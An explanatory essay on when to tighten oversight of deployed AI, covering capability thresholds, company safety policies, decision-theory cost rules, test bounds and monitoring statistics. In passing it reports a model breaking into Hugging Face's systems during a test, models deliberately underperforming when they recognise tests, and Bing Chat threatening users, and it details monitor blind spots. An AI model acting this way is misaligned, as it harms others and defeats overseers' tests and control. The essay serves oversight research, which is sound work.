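# When to tighten oversight of deployed AI: before predicted change or after an incident

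## What it means to tighten oversight early or late

Oversight of an AI system is the set of tests, access limits, monitoring and human review that people use to check and correct it. The companies that build the most capable systems adjust this oversight over time. An anticipatory regime tightens it when a test or forecast suggests that a model has, or will soon have, a dangerous ability, before anyone has come to harm. A reactive regime tightens it after monitoring detects an incident or outsiders report one. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. In both regimes, the signal that prompts the tightening is called the trigger. Most companies use a mixture of the two, so they have to decide which trigger should set off which measure, both for models the public uses and for models used only internally.

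In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced both a predicted change and an incident. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI paused work on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding in September. Separately, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as reasons for stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do. The incident therefore began with a forecasting error, and it happened before release, which shows that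 oversight can be tightened too late even for a model that no customer has used.

### What a company can tighten

Of the six main measures, one exists only before release, one only afterwards, and four at both stages.

| Measure | What tightening looks like | When a company can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | The company delays, narrows or cancels a release | Before release |
| Access limits | Only vetted users get the model, or its riskier functions | Before and after |
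| Refusals and classifiers | The model declines more requests, or filters block dangerous prompts and answers | Before and after |
| Monitoring | Software and staff examine more of the model's activity, and sooner | Before and after, but ordinary users' behaviour appears only after |
| Human approval | A person must confirm certain actions before the model takes them | Before and after |
| Rollback | The company withdraws a model or update and restores an earlier version | After release |

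The "before" period includes a good deal of real use, because companies first use new models in their own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore starts with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, adds alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and then covers protection against large-scale misuse of the public product.

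The release decision is the bluntest measure. In late November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The measures in the middle rows of the table allow finer adjustment. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers: access controls, classifiers that score an answer while the model is still writing it, slower monitoring in which a cheap model passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). Anthropic designed all four layers for a danger it had not yet seen, but the last two respond to what users have already done. Oversight tightened in anticipation of a danger can therefore rely largely on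 reactive measures.

Nearly all of this assumes that the company still controls the model. If it publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone with a copy can undo the refusal training, and the company cannot roll those copies back. Any tightening therefore has to happen before the weights are published.

### The triggers, from earliest to latest

The earliest trigger for tightening oversight is a trend forecast. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, the company told US securities regulators that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than because of any existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that filing with Anthropic's assessment a day earlier that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

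The next trigger is the pre-release evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves before release. The near miss follows, in which something stops a failure before it causes harm, such as when a friendly researcher reports a jailbreak before an attacker has found it. The incident itself comes after that. The latest trigger is accumulated harm, which is damage too small or scattered for any single event to reveal, such as slightly bad advice to a very large number of people. It tends to show up in complaints and statistics long after it began. The detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful change and its discovery.

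Real cases do not pass neatly through all five stages. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was an incident during a pre-release evaluation. The order is still useful because evidence generally gets firmer at later stages, while the amount of harm that can still be prevented shrinks.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. Tightening oversight at that point is anticipatory with respect to harm, since nobody need have misused the ability, but reactive with respect to the ability itself, since a model that has it already exists and staff may have been using it for weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two ways to meet its highest threshold for AI that improves itself. One, which OpenAI labels a leading indicator, is a superhuman AI research scientist. The other, a lagging indicator, is a generation's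 worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would go through several months of accelerated progress before the safeguards were required.

Zinner notes that on 2 November 2026 Anthropic added to its filing an admission that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2.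 Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. With estimates this close, the date of a crossing is partly a matter of judgement, although a trigger is supposed to supply that date.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, set out the general form of an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs the time to prepare them. His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and goes roughly like this:

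1. The developer names a "tripwire" capability. Here, the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
2. It states the safeguards. It may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that coaching out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.
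3. It designs tests of how close a model is to the tripwire.
4. It leaves a buffer, so that the safeguards fall due when the tests put the model near the tripwire and not only when it is clearly past.
5. If it cannot provide the safeguards, it neither deploys nor stores such a model until it can. In practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks, but nobody can run it. Researchers can get closer to it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in organism, or by letting volunteers consult a human expert playing a future model and then turning the transcripts into quicker tests. Both methods are slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, the usual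 test was much simpler, often a set of chemistry or biology questions, and deliberately easier than the real task.

A model that does badly on easy biology tests probably could not coach a beginner through laboratory work, but a good score is weak evidence that it could, because answering questions is very different from supervising someone in a laboratory. Once models pass the easy tests, a developer may be unable to say whether they have the ability. Applying the threshold's safeguards anyway is called precautionary activation. Anthropic reported something close to this in February 2026. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but found this increasingly hard to rule out and the assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

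Karnofsky points out that capability tests can err in both directions. A model may look incapable because the testers prompted it badly, did not fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task) or gave it too few tools. This could lead to a miss, where oversight is not tightened in time to address a real danger. A model may also look capable because it has memorised similar problems from its training data, which produces a false alarm. Step 4 accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, and how large the buffer should be depends on how bad each error would be.

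Part of the scheme's appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous ability soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who doubt it will ever arrive agree to little more than a programme of tests. But both groups need a way to tell whether the "if" condition has been met, and METR's review shows how hard that can be even with the data in hand.

### How the companies use thresholds

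Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine stated conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The dangers they name most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of those three areas (it groups chemical weapons with biological ones). A model at High might help a novice make a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at Critical might help an expert create a new threat, and safeguards are required even during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with pass marks set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, can ask for deeper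 work such as laboratory studies, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework. Three months earlier, it had issued a separate document on its legal duties while still calling the framework the foundation of its approach.

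OpenAI also gives criteria for which dangers deserve thresholds. One is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", leaving no useful time to respond afterwards. This amounts to a sensible rule for choosing between early and late tightening. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind evidently disagree about which dangers can be left until after an incident. Under the 2025 criteria, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse, which are mostly reactive. Google DeepMind, in METR's comparison, covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

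Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own aims. Karnofsky observed that the 2024 version did not tie particular safeguards to particular levels, and that the company would decide case by case. That version therefore defined its thresholds more clearly than what the company would do when a model reached them.

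Anthropic has also loosened its commitments about what it will do when a threshold is reached. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit" to following alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For automated research, the company's own plan consists largely of monitoring and disclosure. It will log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for security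 threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports for outside review. The company can still choose to pause, but the plan does not make a pause automatic.

### What can change after release

A company can test a model, release it, leave it unchanged, and later find that the test results no longer describe what it does. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's capabilities depend on context, prompting, the tools people connect to it and the other software around it.

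New tools are the clearest way an old model could cross a risk threshold. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes a model that, once connected to equipment, can make a dangerous agent without human help, so better equipment could bring an old model to that threshold. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that testers missed and remove refusals. New uses matter too, and Anthropic considers use as well as ability. It refers to a "capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misalignment applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could cross that threshold just by giving a model more of its work.

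A failure that is too rare to show up in most tests can still happen every day once a model has many users. If a model fails badly once in a million conversations, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of showing the failure, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day will produce about a hundred failures a day.

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It requires a new assessment when a significant change, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding a major feature, makes the earlier one out of date. The company makes these changes itself, so it can see them coming. But it depends on monitoring and on following other people's research to notice when an outsider discovers a better way of prompting the model, so even oversight designed mainly to anticipate change has to be partly reactive after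 release.

### What the evidence can show

Decision theory can show when better information is worth waiting for, but the probabilities and losses have to come from other sources. Comparing test results with later behaviour shows how far to trust a pre-release evaluation as a trigger for tighter oversight, and the record of past predictions provides a similar check on capability forecasts. Measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and computing costs shows how much harm false alarms do. Older industries have long records of incidents and responses, but most of their technologies change more slowly than AI.

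Case reports from AI companies are the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret. If a company tightens oversight after an incident, the harm is on record, but if it tightens it because of a forecast and nothing bad follows, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger never existed. Outsiders also see only some of the reasoning. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on the company's forecasts for future models, so the public, as Zinner complains, has the November determination without enough of the evidence to judge it.

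## What decision theory and statistics say about acting early or waiting

Even a company that trusts its forecast of danger has to decide whether to pay for safeguards it may turn out not to need. Six quantities bear on that decision:

- C, the cost of tightening oversight early, in delays, refused requests, computing and staff time
- p, the probability that the danger is real
- L, the loss if the danger is real and nobody does anything about it
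- e, the share of that loss that early tightening prevents
- d, the share that occurs before a reactive regime contains the harm
- R, the cost of the response, such as a rollback and an investigation

A company that tightens early pays C whatever happens. If the danger is real, it also suffers whatever the safeguards fail to prevent, so its expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L. A company that waits pays nothing unless the danger is real, and then it suffers dL and pays R, so its expected cost is p(dL + R). Tightening early is cheaper when

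C < p[(d + e − 1)L + R].

This example uses illustrative values of C = 1, L = 100, e = 0.8 and R = 2. If the company would contain the problem after 30 per cent of the harm has occurred (d = 0.3), the bracket is 12, and early tightening is worthwhile when p is above 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent. If the harm arrives all at once and a response prevents none of it (d = 1), the bracket is 82 and the threshold drops to about 1.2 per cent. The two cases differ only in how fast the company can contain the danger, which is equally likely and equally large in both.

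With these numbers, a company that could contain the harm before it reached 19 per cent of the total would do better to wait, even if it knew the danger was real, because its early safeguards would still let a fifth of the harm through.

The rule slightly understates the case for early tightening because it treats the two regimes as alternatives, when a company that tightens early can still respond to whatever gets through. If it does so at the usual cost of 2, and again holds the damage to 30 per cent of what it would have been, its expected cost is 1 + 8p, against 32p for waiting, and the threshold falls from 8.3 to about 4.2 per cent.

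### What a forecast adds

Suppose 5 per cent of dangers like this are real, and a forecaster raises the alarm for 80 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the others. In 100 cases there will be 23 alarms, 4 right and 19 wrong, so after an alarm p is about 17 per cent. The 77 cases without an alarm include one real danger, so for them p is about 1.3 per cent.

At d = 0.3 the alarm decides the matter, since 17 per cent is above the 8.3 per cent threshold and 1.3 per cent is below it. The company should act on an alarm even though more than four alarms in five are false. At d = 1 the threshold is 1.2 per cent, so the company should tighten with or without an alarm, and the forecast is worth nothing to this particular decision. The expected costs, on the same illustrative numbers, are:

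| Policy | d = 0.3 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always tighten early | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always wait | 1.60 | 5.10 |
| Tighten only after an alarm | 1.35 | 2.05 |

To set a real trigger this way, a company would need measured error rates for its forecaster and a measured C. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes getting p from AI models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of, for example, a biological disaster within one to twelve months. A high enough estimate would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause, which would end once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen. Abaluck leaves the threshold open, apart from the easy case of a 10 per cent risk of extinction within a year. He also concedes that an estimate of p cannot show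 which measure to take. That choice requires estimates of how far each measure would lower the risk (e in the rule above), which are harder to get.

For the most serious dangers, people disagree about p and L by factors of ten or more, but the rule can still narrow their disagreement about what to do. If L is 10,000 and d is 1, a measure costing 1 is worth taking whenever p is above about one in 8,000, so somebody who puts p at 1 per cent and somebody who puts it at 10 per cent should both want it. They will disagree about a measure costing 200, perhaps a long pause, for which the threshold is 2.5 per cent. But with a large enough L, almost any p justifies almost any measure, so the choice of L can determine the answer. Asking for evidence about e gives some protection against this. With the original numbers and d = 1, safeguards that prevented only a tenth of the loss would raise the threshold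 from 1.2 to 8.3 per cent.

### How much clean tests can rule out

If a model fails at rate q and the tests are independent, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for q gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

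A few dozen clean tests can give a useful bound when people can tolerate frequent failures. In *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean runs of a simulated control task are enough to put the failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. A popular AI service needs far more tests. Ten thousand clean tests still allow for a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 30,000 failures a day at 100 million daily uses. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests.

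Kaur argues that this makes tests informative about some dangers but not others, and that a developer can work out which ones before testing. A run of 299 prompts without a failure is enough to reject a failure rate of 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But a run of 520 prompts without a failure reduces the odds that a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by only 23 per cent. A single failure is stronger evidence here than the clean run, and its advantage grows as the harm gets rarer. For rare harms, a developer can therefore use a failed test as a trigger for tighter oversight, but has little reason to relax oversight after a pass.

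Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones help more than additional tests. Kaur imagines an attack that would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

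A developer can also get more information from each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each prompt, instead of only recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of prompts, so they could extrapolate from 900 prompts to 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and a tenfold error is large if the developer is close to its threshold.

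Developers also have to decide when to stop testing. The bound's guarantee holds only if the number of tests is fixed beforehand, so it no longer applies if a developer keeps checking the bound and stops as soon as it looks good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that stays valid under repeated checking. It covers the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, because developers can fix or plan for the kinds they know. The method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. The gambler gains a little with each test that reveals no new kind and loses some with each new kind found. If new kinds were still common, the gambler would be very unlikely to get rich, so a large fortune justifies stopping.

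All these guarantees depend on the tests being a fair sample of real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns against treating such certificates as unconditional safety claims, because audits do not test the assumptions behind them. Kaur mentions that the assumptions can fail if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly on it. In that case, a bound based on ten thousand clean tests applies only to the model's behaviour in tests.

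### How fast monitoring can notice a change

After release, data is plentiful, but the harm may already be under way, and d depends largely on how long the company takes to notice it. Statisticians have studied this problem, called quickest change detection, since the 1950s. E. S. Page worked on it for factory inspection. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), Gary Lorden, who later gave it a firm theoretical basis, came to it partly through work with engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

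Page's method, known as CUSUM, keeps a running score. For each new observation, the monitor divides the observation's probability if the change has happened by its probability if it hasn't, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. The score tends to fall until a change occurs and rise afterward. The monitor resets the score to zero whenever it drops below zero, and raises an alarm if it climbs above a set level.

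A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay. Lorden asked which method has the shortest average delay in the worst case, for a given average interval between false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that CUSUM is the best possible by this standard and give its approximate delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(average interval between false alarms) ÷ D.

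D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change each observation provides on average. It equals the mean of CUSUM's log ratio over observations from the changed system. If the system looks almost the same after the change, D is tiny and the delay is long.

Suppose a harmful event normally occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversation turns, and an update raises the rate to 3 in 100,000. An event is three times as probable after the change, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score. An ordinary turn is slightly less probable, so it subtracts about 0.00002. D, the average change in score per turn of the changed system, is then about 0.000013. If the company will accept one false alarm per billion turns, the formula's numerator is ln(1,000,000,000), or about 20.7. Dividing that by D gives a delay of about 1.6 million monitored turns.

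How long that takes depends on how much the company monitors. The table assumes a service with 100 million turns a day. Its last two rows assume a less accurate monitor, which catches every harmful event but also flags one in every thousand harmless turns.

| What the company monitors | Turns needed | Detection delay | Harmful events meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn, with no mistakes | 1.6 million | 23 minutes | About 50 |
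| 10,000 turns a day, with no mistakes | 1.6 million | 160 days | About 480,000 |
| Every turn, flagging 1 in 1,000 harmless ones | 105 million | 25 hours | About 3,200 |
| 10,000 turns a day, flagging 1 in 1,000 harmless ones | 105 million | 29 years | About 32 million |

The imprecise monitor performs so badly because it also flags about 100 harmless turns, so a rise in real events from 1 to 3 appears as a rise in flags from about 101 to 103. This is a good statistical reason for layered monitoring of the kind Anthropic described in 2024, in which a stronger model checks whatever a cheaper one flags.

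Accepting more false alarms shortens the detection delay only slightly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. With the small but accurate sample, one false alarm per billion turns means about one every 270 years, which is stricter than anybody needs. Allowing one every ten years, or one per 36.5 million monitored turns, would cut the delay only from 160 days to about 134. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer than one per billion turns would lengthen the delay by a third. The size of the change matters far more. A rise from 1 event to 10 per 100,000 turns would show up after about 150,000 turns, or 15 days of the small sample.

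Real detectors fall well short of these figures. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) calculated how soon a monitor could notice that a model had started making things up in the middle of an answer. With one false alarm per hundred tokens (the word fragments in which models write), Lorden's bound on the delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. Much of the gap arose because their scores captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

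The worked example also assumes that turns are independent, which is hard to defend for deployed models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that the tools and documents a model draws on keep changing. A single persistent attacker could produce dozens of harmful events in an hour, and those events could look just like the result of a faulty update. Some versions of the theory allow for dependent observations, but they require a model of how the observations depend on one another.

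A forecast can help a monitor detect a change sooner. In a version of the problem that the mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved, the monitor is given the probability of a change at each step. Veeravalli and Banerjee's formula for the detection delay has a larger denominator in this case, so the delay is shorter. When the change is faint, knowing these probabilities can contribute more to detection than the data do. A company that expects trouble after a particular update could therefore make its alarms more sensitive for a few weeks, which would disrupt users much less than restricting the model.

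None of this helps with a danger that does its full damage the first time it occurs. In that case d is 1 however good the monitoring is, so any protection has to come before the first incident.

### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

The cost rule assumes that the company decides once, but often it can wait and learn more before deciding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined this choice for the development of wild land. Development is irreversible, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later, when they know more about its value. Anyone who expects to learn more should therefore develop the land now only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by an extra margin. That margin is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

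Publishing a model's weights is about as irreversible as anything an AI company does. Suppose, again for illustration, that publication brings a benefit of 6 and a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 100. Publishing today is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so a company that considered only whether to publish today would do so. But if three more months of testing, at a cost of 1, would reveal whether the loss would occur, the company could publish only in the 95 per cent of cases where it would not. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 6 − 1 = 4.7.

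Now suppose the company offers the model through its own servers and can roll it back after a tenth of the loss has occurred if the danger proves real. Even if a rollback eliminates the whole benefit, releasing at once is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. That is better than waiting, although the danger is just as likely as before.

People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to the value of waiting for information, so it matters which step they want to delay. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo. That is usually the release, but the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when it makes firms invest in equipment with only one use. A company can quickly switch off a filter, but it would be much harder to revive a product line that it had closed to comply with a new law.

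Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. This is only partly true for AI. Developers can test a model in the laboratory without releasing it, but much of how people use it becomes clear only after release. A company that needs to know how people will use its model will learn little by waiting, and a small, reversible release is a better way to find out.

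Expecting better science justifies more caution now only under some conditions. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a good whose use may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how serious the damage is. Better information will help people manage the risk in future, which is a reason for less caution today, but it also raises the value of having kept exposure low. In the model, the second effect outweighs the first only if the decision-maker's prudence (the tendency to set more aside when the future is uncertain) is more than twice their aversion to risk. This condition concerns the decision-maker's preferences, so testing an AI system cannot settle whether it holds.

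When p is unknown, the argument from irreversibility is stronger than the cost rule, because it requires only that a step can't be undone and that waiting offers a good chance of learning something. The second condition is easy to overlook. If the worry is a one-in-a-million failure and the company spends an extra three months running another 10,000 test prompts, it will probably know no more at the end than at the start, and it will have lost three months. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, count a dislike of unknown odds as a further reason to act early, but they also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and that governments can use precaution to disguise protectionism.

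### Safety rules beforehand or liability afterwards

So far the company has borne the whole loss. In practice much of L falls on other people, and a company that compares C only with its own share will tighten too late. The law can correct this with safety rules that apply before any harm, or with liability, which makes the company pay afterwards. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and found that the choice turns on four things:

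1. *Who knows more about the risk.* If the company does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the company to choose the precautions.
2. *Whether the company could pay for the harm.* If it could not, liability deters it too little.
3. *Whether it might escape a lawsuit.* Harm that is scattered, slow or hard to trace favours regulation.
4. *What each system costs to run.* Regulators have to supervise everybody, while courts act only when somebody has suffered harm.

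AI companies know more about their models than governments do, which favours liability for ordinary failures such as a faulty refund or a leaked document. The second point seems decisive for catastrophes. If a company worth 10 faces the earlier loss of 100, safeguards would cut that loss to 20, but either amount would bankrupt it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend even 1 on them. The third point matters most for accumulated harm, because few of the people affected would connect their losses with the model.

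Liability is attractive when p is in dispute because no official has to estimate it. The company makes its own estimate and pays if it is wrong. But this leaves the decision to whoever is most inclined to think the danger is imaginary, and if L exceeds the company's assets, the company loses less from a mistake than everyone else does. Shavell thought that society would usually do best to use liability and regulation together.

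Liability can also discourage companies from learning about dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies about internal documents that describe dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show them to a jury. The paper proposes making such documentation compulsory and letting courts compare each developer's records with those of its competitors.

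### The dispute over waiting for evidence

In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them unprepared or make it too late to act.

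In a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to address them. The essay appeared during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton went further, arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against.

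If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can supply a value of p for the cost rule. But a government that declines to act is also making a choice, which the rule supports only if p is below some threshold. So their argument counts as much against confidence that p is low as against confidence that it is high. It is a stronger objection to expensive measures, where small differences in a made-up value of p would change whether the rule favors acting.

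Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened its users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented danger until it happens. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. By the exact form of the 3/n bound, nine clean flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 28 per cent, so they justified much less confidence than the engineers may have felt.

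They also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, and complain that five of the Bommasani essay's authors had commercial affiliations that the essay did not list. The essay's website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These affiliations are a reason to read the essay carefully, but they don't affect whether a high standard of evidence is the right one.

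Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, through registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Under the cost rule, process rules have a low C, and they can also improve forecasts and shorten detection delays. Critics may object that the paperwork is a burden or a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of it, and that if legislators later go further because of the information, evidence-based policy will have worked as it should.

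On this point the two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The Bommasani essay also calls for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in either. It asks for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. An article in Transformer, an AI policy publication, pointed out that this is very nearly an if-then commitment. The two camps now disagree mostly about how much proof the "if" should require, and the d in the cost rule suggests that the answer should vary with the danger. It is reasonable to require a demonstrated problem when a company can contain the harm quickly, but when it can't, that requirement means accepting a first catastrophe to get the evidence.

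More evidence is useful only to someone who can act on it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build expertise, legal powers and information channels now, while avoiding heavy regulation until the need is clear. They expect this to cost taxpayers something and AI companies very little. According to the Transformer article, legislation might take another 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire, which supports their case. A government that starts drafting only then has a d close to 1 for any harm that unfolds in less than two years, however good its evidence is by that point.

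## Do pre-release tests predict how a model behaves in use?

A company that tightens oversight because of a pre-release evaluation needs to know how often such evaluations are right. It can check directly by recording a forecast before release and comparing it with counts of what the model does in use. Most safety tests are poorly suited to this because testers usually pick prompts that are likely to make a model misbehave. A 5 per cent failure rate on those prompts gives little idea how often ordinary users will see a failure.

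In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) present a test that does produce forecasts. They replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a newer model in place of the original. OpenAI already relies on the method to some extent. According to a forum summary of the paper, the results have informed safeguards and deployment decisions.

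### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard whatever came after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
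4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions by which an AI grader will recognise each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders count the same behaviours in real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, the team tried simulating several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

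The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours it tracked, 11 involved content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as sensitive, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier releases retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

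Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. The first covered only nine of the behaviours and came from OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second assumed that a new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

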